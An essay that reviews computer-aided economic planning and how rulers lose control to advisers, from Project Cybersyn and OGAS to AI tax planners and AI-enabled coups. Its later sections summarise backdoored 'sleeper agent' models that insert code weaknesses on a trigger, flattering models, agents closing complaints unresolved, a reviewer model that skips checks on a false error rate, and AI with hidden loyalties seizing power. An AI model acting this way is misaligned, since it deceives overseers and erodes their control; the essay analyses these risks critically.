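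Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later argued that modern computers had removed the obstacle to detailed planning. They proposed planning in physical quantities with input–output tables and valuing goods by the hours of labour needed to make them. For example, a unit of fuel might take one hour of direct work and a unit of machines two. Adding the work that went into the inputs, and into the inputs of those inputs, brings the totals to about 2.8 hours for fuel and 3.2 for machines. A planner could use such figures to choose between production methods without market prices.

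This is a fairly good reply to Mises, though hours of labour are a poor measure of whether copper is scarce. Linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent, deals with that by calculating an accounting price for every scarce resource. But both approaches need a list of the available production methods and a stated goal for the plan, and Hayek argued that no planner has such a list.

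### What more computing power would settle

More computing power answers the objection that planners could never solve so many equations, but even people who favour planning admit that it doesn't answer Hayek's objection about knowledge. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which argues for planning, treats computation as a solved problem but calls the knowledge objection "still very valid", because a planner would not know what to compute.

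AI weakens part of Hayek's objection. Tills, meters and delivery records already collect much scattered knowledge, and an AI agent could phone every depot manager each morning to ask what had changed. A model can also learn some unspoken skills from recordings, such as recognizing the engine noises that come before a breakdown. Knowledge that competition creates is much harder to collect from records and recordings. A planner could let rival teams develop products and test them on real customers, but it would have to give them resources that the plan would otherwise use elsewhere, and accept that most would fail. An economy that did this on a large scale would start to look like a market.

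Managers' reasons to misreport don't depend on computing power. They can get spare fuel by exaggerating their needs and an easier target by understating their capacity. Auditors can make lying less attractive. Fernández Salguero simulated 1,500 claimants who exaggerated their needs by 15% to 140%, with a penalty for reports that were more than 24% away from an auditor's estimate. The audit caught 91% of the lies, and on average claimants didn't benefit from lying. However, the simulated claimants picked their exaggerations at random. A real manager who learned about the 24% threshold would presumably exaggerate by a smaller amount, such as 20%, to avoid the penalty.

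The same work compares a computer planner with two simulated markets. In ten invented economies, the planner's average loss (lower is better) was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for one with stronger hedging. After a simulated fuel shock, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, while the ordinary market left 78%.

Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence that planning works better, citing the simulation's design. The program assigned 140 firms at random to 150 industries and did not let them move, so in a typical run 61 industries had no producer. The planner knew the true input requirements and was instructed to protect essential goods, while the markets had no reserves or rationing. The code fixed the planner's score for violating people's rights at zero. The simulation therefore mostly shows that essentials are supplied first when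 a rule requires it, and a government could also apply such a rule in a market economy.

### Chile's operations room

Chile tried a modest version of computer-aided planning under Salvador Allende, the socialist president elected in 1970. His government had nationalised industries faster than it could manage them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer for help, and they started Project Cybersyn.

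Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes the system's four parts. Telex machines sent production figures from factories to Santiago, where software on a single mainframe checked them for unusual changes. A simulator was meant to let officials try out policies. Managers would meet in an operations room to discuss problems that people lower down had failed to solve. Cybersyn therefore automated only the choice of what deserved attention and left people to decide what to do about it.

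According to *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006), the operations room of Chile's Project Cybersyn never came into use and the simulator remained an experiment. The telex network was the only part that the government used regularly, and it was a success. When 40,000 truck drivers went on strike in October 1972, officials exchanged about 2,000 messages a day to find out which roads were open and where fuel was needed. One official credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks whose drivers were still loyal to the government. After the strike, the government received daily reports based on figures a few days old, instead of waiting six months. By May 1973, about 27% of the nationalised firms, with half of the sector's revenue, were connected to the system to some degree.

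Factory managers needed constant reminders to send their daily figures, and a member of the team wrote that he had not met one who was really motivated by the project's main idea. Opposition critics called the project a tool of surveillance. Beer wanted workers to help build the models of their factories, but engineers often talked down to them or dealt only with management, and most workers never heard of the system. He also planned to put meters in a sample of homes so that people could signal whether they were pleased with political speeches on television.

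The army overthrew Allende in September 1973, before Cybersyn was finished, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The governments of Brazil and South Africa, both repressive at the time, had invited Beer to build similar systems. They evidently thought the same tools could help a government that had no interest in its workers' opinions.

### The Soviet network

The Soviet plan was far larger. Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kyiv, designed a network called OGAS to collect economic data from the whole country. Some 20,000 mainframes at major production sites would send it to hundreds of regional centres, according to the New East Digital Archive. In an October 1962 memo, one of President Kennedy's advisers warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the Soviet Union a "tremendous advantage".

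In 1970 the leadership refused to pay for the project, which the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, had opposed (P2P Foundation, *OGAS*). A party congress still endorsed the idea the next year, and many separate systems followed. According to the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), written by an outside contractor, fewer than 10% of enterprises had a computerised management system after two decades, and most of those used it for accounting.

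Factory managers had good reasons not to want a computer. Installing one disrupted production and put their targets at risk, and a working system would have made it harder to control what their superiors knew. Some of this secrecy was selfish, but it could also be useful. A manager with a hidden stock of fuel could keep the factory running when the plan failed to deliver. A system that exposed every hidden stock would have made the economy easier to command, but it might also have made shortages more disruptive unless the plan had become much more reliable at the same time.

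In Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015), the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how each ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others, to avoid sharing information or power. Lower-level officials reported figures that made them look good. The paperwork grew from roughly 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, and a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

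Benjamin Peters, who wrote a book about the Soviet networks, told Ilana Gershon in an interview that the projects failed because self-interested institutions competed without restraint. He rejects technological backwardness as the explanation. The CIA's contractor gave more weight to equipment, describing slow and unreliable computers, poor telephone lines and too little training. Both accounts could be partly right, so OGAS is weak evidence about what modern computers could do. Better hardware would have solved the problems the contractor described, but it would not have stopped the institutions from competing. Voters and courts barely constrained the Soviet leadership, and it still couldn't get its own ministries to share data.

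### Learning to set taxes in a simulation

Recent research has mostly been about setting income tax rates, a smaller problem than planning a whole economy. The best-known attempt, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), simulated a world where AI agents with different skills gathered resources, traded and built houses. Each agent learned by trial and error to earn as much as it could for as little work as possible. Another AI, the planner, set the tax rates for each of ten simulated years and learned which rates raised social welfare. The program shared the revenue equally among the agents.

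Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly they respond to tax. In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner's rates were nearly the same as the formula's. In a more complicated world with four agents, one measure of welfare, which gave more weight to people on low incomes, was 8% higher under the planner than under the formula. Another, which multiplied productivity by equality, was 12% higher. These gains came even though the agents had learned to avoid tax.

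That last result suggests that a finance ministry could use simulated taxpayers to find loopholes in a draft tax law and close them before it passes. The simulated tax rates are harder to apply to a country because they come from a model of four agents building houses. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for any real economy, and their follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse using its learned policies in actual policymaking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage depends on the chosen definition of welfare and on people not reacting in ways that the simulation leaves out. Real taxpayers can, for example, emigrate or vote the government out.

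### Language models as planners and as citizens

Newer projects use language models, which can take instructions in ordinary words. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model act as a planner and set tax rates for up to 100 simulated workers, with incomes and occupations drawn from American census data. Each worker was a language model with a short biography, such as that of a small technology company owner who regarded higher taxes as a punishment for success. The planner set rates for the seven American tax brackets, waited for the workers to change their hours, and then adjusted the rates again. In one version, the workers could vote the planner out.

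Welfare was higher than under Saez's formula according to the abstract, but similar according to the introduction, so a cautious reading is that a small language model can roughly match the formula in this world. *TaxAgent* (2025) also reports that a language model designed taxes that increased equality without much loss of productivity.

A test of the planner's instructions is more relevant to human control. With the full prompt, the planner reached 85% of the best achievable welfare. When Karten and colleagues removed a sentence telling it to settle on whatever had worked best so far, it reached only 63%, even though the goal was the same. A minister who approved the goal but never read the prompt would have missed an instruction that greatly affected the result.

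The simulated citizens may be a bigger weakness than the planner. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated Nepali town run by 100 language-model agents for up to 26 weeks. Twenty agents given 5,000 rupees still had 97% of it after almost two weeks, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. With twelve times as many tourists, business revenue was more than four times as high, but wages hardly changed, and the agents changed fewer than 1% of menu prices.

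A government that tested a recession payment on this town would conclude that giving people money is useless. It might also get a different answer from another supplier's software, since replacing the underlying model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured. Both models they compared were fairly small, and stronger ones may behave more like people. But a ministry would need to check that against real households before relying on the simulation, and it often lacks good data on how households react to a new policy.

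### Whether choosing the objective is enough

Suppose all these technical problems were solved, so that the software had accurate data and always found the best plan for the goals it was given. The two-industry economy shows why ministers might still not be in full control.

Suppose the government wants to raise consumers' supply of machines from 20 units to 30. It doesn't know what it will have to give up to do this, because that depends on which industry runs out of capacity.

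| Situation | Machines for consumers | Fuel for consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Both industries can expand | 30 | 50 |
| Fuel output can't exceed 85 | 30 | 46.7 |
| Machine output can't exceed 60 | 30 | 30 |

If fuel is the bottleneck, ten more machines leave consumers with 3.3 fewer units of fuel. If machines are the bottleneck, consumers lose 20 units, because the fuel industry needs machines too and has to shrink to release them. Most ministers would want to know this before deciding, but they can't learn it until somebody has solved the plan. Ministers therefore can't settle goals and means in two separate steps. They have to see a solution, reconsider the goal and ask for another solution.

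Software could be very good at showing how much pursuing each goal would set back the others, and how much a minister's priorities would have to change before a different plan became the best. Fernández Salguero notes that this calculation is practical even with eleven competing aims. Considering these results takes up the minister's time, however, and a minister who has time for only one plan will depend on whoever chose it, as was true long before computers.

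Somebody also has to turn the goals into numbers, which involves political choices. In an invented example, tax plan A gives a productivity of 100 and an equality score of 0.60, while plan B gives 85 and 0.75. If the software multiplies the two numbers, as in one version of the AI Economist, it picks plan B, by 63.75 to 60. If it maximises productivity as long as equality stays above 0.5, it picks plan A. Both formulas fit a minister's request for "a fair and productive economy". In the LLM Economist, the formula divides each worker's utility by income, so the utility of someone earning $20,000 counts ten times as much as that of someone earning $200,000.

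Constraints can matter even more than weights. When software adds up a score, a large enough gain in output can outweigh a violation of someone's rights. If the government thinks that some rights should never be traded for other gains, it has to treat them as constraints, so that the software discards every plan that violates them before comparing the rest. Whoever writes the code decides which approach the government follows, and may not realise that the choice is political.

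Coding errors can change policy too. The benchmark that Fernández Salguero examined was meant to give rights a weight of at least 0.12. The code raised low weights to 0.12 and then rescaled all the weights to add up to one. If the weights for rights and for essential goods had both started at 0.02, raising them would have brought the total to 1.2, and rescaling would have cut both to 0.10. A minister who had ordered the minimum would have had no reason to suspect that the final weight was below it.

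Even so, a published formula could give citizens more control than they have over an ordinary ministry. Officials have always weighed one aim against another on ministers' behalf, usually without writing down how. If a formula states the weights explicitly, journalists can print them and the opposition can attack them. This argument is weaker for language models, because a planner told in words to "balance growth and fairness" has no weight to publish. Officials would have to estimate one by giving the planner many hypothetical choices and recording which options it picked.

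Parliament could vote on the weights, as it votes on tax rates, but members would have to keep revisiting them. Suppose they decided that a machine was worth one unit of fuel. While fuel was the bottleneck, making an extra machine would mean giving up a third of a unit of fuel, so the software would make as many machines for consumers as it could. Once machines became the bottleneck, an extra one would mean giving up two units, and the software would make as few for consumers as the rules allowed. The same vote would produce opposite plans, and members would find out only if somebody told them that the bottleneck had moved.

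## How rulers have lost control to those who prepare their decisions

Members of parliament who need somebody to tell them that a bottleneck has moved depend on people who know more than they do, as rulers always have. Historians and political scientists were studying the effects of this dependence long before anyone worried about AI.

### The amateur and the officials

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes the core of that account as a hierarchy of trained, disciplined officials who follow impersonal rules. Weber thought this kind of administration was faster, cheaper and more precise than any earlier kind, much as a machine outperforms work by hand.

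Weber also thought that trained officials put their ruler in a weak position. The "political master" faces them as an amateur faces experts, and Weber believed this was true of kings, elected presidents, parliaments and a people voting in referendums. Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees against serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

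In Weber's view, an absolute monarch is in some ways the weakest ruler, because everything he knows about the government comes from his officials. A constitutional king can also learn from public criticism of his officials, so he controls them better. If Weber was right, a ruler who silences critics to gain power over the country loses some control of his officials.

Rulers protected their control by making experts argue in front of them, so that each would expose the others' mistakes. In Persia, the Shah had telegraph officials report events in the provinces directly to him instead of through the local authorities, and anyone could telegraph him a complaint. New technology can therefore help rulers as well as their intermediaries.

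Weber did not claim that officials always win. He pointed out that slaves were indispensable to slave economies yet had no power. He also noted that a bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who takes control of it, including an occupying army that replaces only the top officials. This is slightly at odds with the story about Frederick, but officials can obey a ruler in general and still frustrate particular orders.

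### How principals fight back

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about how far Weber's worry applies to modern legislatures. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and that delegating a decision therefore means giving it up. The other points to how much oversight legislators carry out and assumes that it is enough.

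McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), argue in detail that politicians can control an agency without understanding everything it does. They can set up watchdog agencies or rely on "fire alarms", complaints from the people a law was supposed to help, which takes much less effort than monitoring the agency themselves. Above all, they can choose the agency's procedures. For example, a law can require a drug company to prove that its product is safe, or require the agency to prove that a chemical is dangerous, and this choice affects thousands of later decisions that no politician will see.

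Procedures matter because politicians often can't undo what an agency has already done. Suppose a pollution law needs the consent of two chambers and a president. One chamber wants to cut emissions by 20%, the other by 30% and the president by 40%, and they settle on 30%. The agency then writes rules that cut emissions by 36%. Both chambers want to go back to 30%, but the president prefers 36% and vetoes the correction. The original deal is lost even though everyone can see what the agency did. McCubbins and his colleagues value the American requirement that agencies publish proposed rules for comment, because it gives politicians time to step in before the agency acts. Such notice matters more when software can apply a new rule to a million files overnight.

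Some evidence counts against them. In *Regulation and Governance*, Woods analysed a survey of American state administrators. Where agencies had to carry out studies such as cost–benefit analysis before making a rule, administrators thought elected politicians had less influence over the rule's content. The survey measured only perceptions, but the result makes sense if the studies give more influence to the people who can do them. *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* (2003) objects to the theory itself for treating the executive as a mere agent of Congress, when presidents have often changed institutions on their own initiative.

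Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, thinks the law on agencies is still a useful guide to delegating work to AI. Agencies already know more than the legislatures and courts that supervise them, and they may drift from their original goals. The law governs when and what a legislature may delegate, and which procedures the agency must follow. But procedures that rely on complaints work only if someone at the top acts on the complaints, and under Robodebt ministers failed to do so for nearly three years.

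### Why an informed subordinate gets his way

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a ruler can lose control without anyone disobeying. A superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but if they know little about the options, they will sensibly approve it, because picking an alternative blindly could be worse. Effective control, which the paper calls "real authority", therefore goes to whoever has the information.

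In their model the principal learns about the options with probability E and the subordinate does so with probability e. The best option is worth B to the principal, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, the principal can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

For example, the best option might be worth 100 to a minister and her subordinate's favourite 60, and the subordinate might be informed about 90% of matters. If the minister is informed about half of all matters, she gets 50 + 27 = 77 on average. If her workload grows until she is informed about only a tenth, she gets 10 + 48.6 = 58.6. The subordinate's favourite then prevails in 81% of matters instead of 45%, although the minister's legal powers have not changed.

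Aghion and Tirole also argue that people who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good options, which is a reason to let subordinates have their way. Software does not need this encouragement, so a minister gives up less by keeping the right to overrule an AI system than by keeping the right to overrule people. But she still has to find the time to use that right.

### Three Chinese courts

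*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to imperial China, where emperors had the final say over a territory too large for them to observe. It describes three episodes in which people near the throne gained effective control while the emperor kept his formal authority, and matches each to a feature of current AI systems.

The earliest case took place near the end of the Qin dynasty, in the third century BC. The chancellor, Zhao Gao, was planning a revolt and wanted to know who would resist. According to the historian Sima Qian, he brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who called it a deer prosecuted, and the rest were too frightened of him to tell the emperor much that was useful.

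In Niu's account, the AI counterpart is a language model that flatters its users. Developers train many models on people's ratings of their answers, so if raters prefer agreement, the training rewards it. Niu cites research by Sharma and colleagues (2023) in which models agreed with users' mistaken opinions. A minister who asks such a model why her housing plan will work may get six good reasons without any warning that it could fail.

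The parallel is fairly loose. The emperor could see that the animal was a deer, and the officials who lied were trying to please the chancellor. A flattering model's answers are skewed towards pleasing the minister herself. She can counter this, for example by asking for the case against her plan without revealing whose plan it is, whereas Zhao Gao's officials had no comparably safe way to tell the truth.

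The Tang episode is a better match. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time these men gained the power to send some reports ahead and hold others back, so they could influence decisions without always having to forge anything. For example, a report of famine could not affect the emperor's decision to approve a military campaign if it arrived afterward.

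Many AI systems retrieve documents before they answer. The software converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, measures how close each document is to the question, and passes only the closest few to the language model. Suppose a minister asks whether a cut in housing benefit has caused hardship, and the software picks ten documents out of 4,000. A report on rising evictions that never mentions the benefit might rank eleventh and be left out. The minister would get a well-sourced answer and have no reason to suspect anything was missing. Unlike the eunuchs, the software can keep an exact record of what it left out, and Niu wants governments to require one.

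In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself, which left the throne with more paperwork than one person could handle. Secretaries began reading the incoming documents and attaching to each a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own. According to the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

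An official who receives a decision drafted by AI is in much the same position, because approving the draft takes only a signature, while rejecting it means redoing the work. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes a similar point about companies, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign. Niu's modern example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the court punished him in 2023. But the opposing lawyers had looked for the cases and could not find them, a protection an emperor did not have when he read a secretary's slip.

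Niu chose these episodes to illustrate how rulers lose control, so they can't show how often it happens. Rulers sometimes regained control. The Qing emperors, who followed the Ming, had officials write to them directly and in secret, which let the emperors bypass the secretaries.

### What ambition did for emperors

The analogy is weakest on motives. Zhao Gao wanted power and the eunuchs had private interests, while software that ranks documents has nothing to gain from their order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, but a badly defined goal can still make it do the wrong thing, as Wuttke and colleagues warned. For example, an agent told to resolve complaints quickly may close them unresolved. An agent may also act on information that the principal never saw and would have rejected.

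*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more cautious, saying only that most present-day agents "arguably" have no hidden agenda. It expects this to change as more autonomous agents act for many different people and organisations. The people around the software already have ambitions. A supplier wants its contract renewed, and an official who writes a system's instructions can decide which reports count as relevant. Such an official might not need to frighten others, as Zhao Gao did, to control what a ruler is told.

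Competition between ministers also protected rulers, because an emperor could learn about one minister's mistakes from a rival who wanted the job. Two AI systems have no such rivalry, and they may make the same mistakes if developers trained them on similar material. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that, because of such shared mistakes, using AI to check AI can create false confidence.

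However, a minister has powers over software that no emperor had over a chancellor. She can have her staff run the same file a thousand times, change one fact to see whether the answer changes, or replace the system without risking a coup. These are large advantages, but only if the government makes the effort to use them.

### Ten countries with quiet records

Niu also looks for the same pattern in statistics from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. The main outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, contains at least one for a given country in a given year. The main predictor is the United Nations' Online Service Index, which scores how well a government provides services online, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the regression is

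failure recorded (1 or 0) = country constant + b × last year's index + c × year.

The country constant accounts for lasting differences between countries, so b reflects changes within each country. The table gives Niu's main results. The last row uses a different predictor, a UN index of education and skills.

| Outcome | Predictor | Coefficient (standard error) | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
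| Any recorded AI failure, linear model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| Any recorded AI failure, logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| Recorded failures per million people (log) | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |
| Concentration of AI talent (log) | Education and skills | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 |

In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 in the online services index goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure. In the logit model, the same rise goes with a fall of nearly half in the odds. The logit model covers only six countries because it must exclude any country that had a recorded failure in every year or in none.

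Niu suggests that digitally capable governments absorb failures internally, so fewer become public. A simpler explanation is that these governments have fewer failures, and Niu concedes that the data can't rule it out. Niu argues against it by citing Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which went on for years in two countries with very good digital services. These cases show that harm can build up while a government's record looks good. But we know about them because they became scandals, and looking only at scandals leaves out any system that stayed quiet because it worked. Newspapers had also reported Robodebt's wrong debts long before ministers ended the scheme.

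The third row of the table is meant to help decide between the two explanations. Niu reasons that if digital government made AI safer, it should also reduce the number of failures in the years when some became public, but the coefficient is close to zero. However, this regression has the same 80 observations as the first one, which includes years with no recorded failure, so it doesn't seem to be restricted to the years when failures became public.

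The main result is also fragile. A 95% confidence interval suited to only ten countries runs from about −2.1 to 0.1 for the linear coefficient, so it includes zero. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the 80 observations rest on about 40 actual readings. A straight-line trend can't capture a sudden worldwide change such as the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. The database also includes failures by private companies, and a ministry's internal procedures would do little to hide those.

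Better data could show which explanation is right. If capable governments hide failures, those that come out should be older and larger by the time they do. If capable governments have fewer failures, outside auditors should find fewer errors in files that nobody has complained about. Until someone collects such data, the simpler explanation is at least as good as Niu's. Niu is still right that a minister can't tell from a lack of reported failures alone whether her government has few failures or hides them.

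### When it pays to sign without reading

An emperor who approved every slip was not necessarily lazy. Suppose an official receives permits drafted by AI. Checking one properly costs €600 in staff time, a wrong permit does €1 million of damage, and a check finds half of the errors. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong, a check is worth

1/1,000 × 1/2 × €1,000,000 = €500.

That is less than it costs, so the official should sign, even though the verification gap covers everything in the permit.

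Suppose that a software update or a change in the law raises the error rate to one in 50. Checking all 1,000 permits a year would now cost €600,000 and prevent €10 million of damage, or €10,000 per check. But an official who never checks doesn't see that the rate has risen, although checking about 300 permits picked at random would very probably have revealed it. The damage might also reveal the increase, unless it takes years to appear or falls on people whom nobody in the office hears from.

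The official's original confidence that checks were unnecessary would also have been expensive to justify. Checking costs more than it saves if fewer than about one draft in 833 is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a formula for how many clean audits in a row it takes to be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given level. For one in 833, it takes about 2,500 if an audit finds every error, and about 5,000 if it finds only half. At €600 each, 5,000 audits would cost about €3 million.

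Lijo also shows that better AI may not mean fewer mistakes in the finished work. In one example, an official takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, fixing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses ten hours. If 10% of drafts are wrong, it is best to check each one for about 12 minutes, and if only 1% are wrong, for about 50 seconds. In both cases roughly 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the official spends less time checking when the AI is more accurate. Errors in the finished work become rarer only when the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

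All of this assumes that whoever decides whether to check also pays for the mistakes. Suppose the permit office bears only a tenth of the damage and one draft in 200 is wrong. A check is worth €2,500 to the country but only €250 to the office, so the office signs without checking. Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to spread through the economy, because AI makes work cheaper to produce while checking it still takes human time. Each organisation can then rationally use unchecked output even where doing so is harmful overall.

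Officials who hand the checking to another AI system still need to know the error rate. Lijo had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review short AI-drafted briefs of company figures. The instructions counted each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong. In one test, 30% were. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it looked things up in all 40 reviews and no error got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Like the permit official, it reasoned correctly from a wrong number. Adding a warning that the 3% was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

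Making answers easier to check works better than telling people to be careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with an AI's answer when it was easier to verify or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. If a permit check cost €100, it would be worth doing even at an error rate of one in 1,000. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), full review is likely to be worthwhile for tasks such as copying figures from a document, but not for work that depends heavily on judgement.

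## Whether a small group at the top could keep control of an automated state

Rulers have always depended on many people for labour as well as information. Even a minister who signs permits without reading them needs people to collect the taxes that fund the permit office and to close factories that operate without a permit. AI that could do nearly all of this work would end rulers' dependence on human labour, and researchers disagree about who would gain. Some expect almost everyone, including leaders, to lose influence. Others fear that the ruling group (the few people who would still give orders) would become too powerful to remove.

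### What a state needs from its people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve people partly because they need them. Workers pay taxes, clerks carry out policies and soldiers keep order, so a government that treats them all badly will eventually run short of money, staff and protection. Elections also keep governments responsive, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect the need for people matters even more. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens for resources. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

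The next assumption in the argument is that AI could supply what citizens supply now. A hypothetical country shows how this would change a finance minister's calculations. Its income is 100 a year, of which workers earn 60, roughly their share in the United States. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, so it collects 18 from workers and 8 from companies, or 26 in total. A policy that cut wages by a third would reduce its revenue by 6, or 23%.

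If AI tripled the country's income to 300 while wages fell to 30, the government would collect 9 from workers and 54 from companies. The same policy would then cost it 3 of its 63, or less than 5%. A minister who cared only about revenue would have little reason to worry about people's jobs, though one who wanted to be re-elected would still have a strong reason, provided that elections still decided who governed.

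The claim that AI will take over this much of the economy is a forecast. There is better evidence that governments will use AI wherever they can. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry with other states, lower costs and the promise of closer control to push governments towards it. The United Arab Emirates' plan to move half of federal government work to AI agents suggests that these pressures are real.

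Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue. Politicians would still vote on laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law was. Crime might fall and public services might improve, but citizens would find it harder to understand decisions or to protest effectively, because the state would no longer need their cooperation. In the worst case, the state would come to treat people as a nuisance. Nobody has direct evidence for this last part of the argument, since no state has ever been able to do without its people.

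### Governments that live on oil

The closest real cases are what political scientists call rentier states, countries whose governments are funded mainly by income from oil. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of important groups such as the army. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of what happens when a state depends less on its people. Their argument implies that oil should make countries less democratic, which scholars have debated for decades.

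The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil could keep taxes low and hand out favours, they could spend more on internal security, and their people were less likely to move into the kinds of work that had led people elsewhere to demand a say in government.

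Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons do not separate the effect of oil from the other differences between Kuwait and Denmark. Monarchs ruled in the Gulf long before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800, and did not find that countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals.

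Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. They found that once governments had control, oil did make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies. This seems the most convincing reading, because the theory is about money that reaches the government. But it is mostly evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

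A state funded by AI could be worse than an oil state. Oil governments still need clerks, teachers and soldiers, and many of them employ a large share of their own citizens. But a government can easily seize an oil field, while AI profits may go to companies based abroad, so many governments might lose the taxes on wages without gaining the taxes on AI. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) considers an unlikely but severe version of this, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

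### Fewer people who can refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, worry that a few leaders could use AI to seize power or make their hold on it permanent. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to help, or at least to stand aside. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president and planned to storm the Russian parliament. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within days.

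Even a small chance of refusal adds up when a plot needs many people. Suppose it needs 1,000, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or of warning a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or warns a journalist is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does the work of all but ten, the chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Real people influence each other, so the figures would be less extreme. Fear can keep a whole regiment quiet, and one public refusal can encourage others. But a plot that needs fewer people should still be easier to carry out.

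Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of government could have officials install AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty that testers don't find. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than its opponents.

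The evidence for these premises is uneven. There is good historical evidence that refusals matter, although they don't always succeed. The prosecutors who resigned in Manhattan made an order public but didn't stop it. Hidden loyalties have experimental support. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The premise with the least support is that AI can replace the people who might refuse. It can already do much office work, but no army has shown that it can hold a capital city with machines alone.

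The two arguments predict opposite results for leaders, but the same change would cause both. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", would not take bribes, build up power of their own or challenge orders out of conviction. A leader would find this attractive for the same reasons that it worries Davidson and colleagues. Whether the leader then gained or lost power would depend on whether the AI was successfully controlled. A reader's comment under *AI-enabled coups* applies this point to the plotters, who would have to trust their AI with few people left to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, it might take power in their place.

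### Between an overpowering state and a failing one

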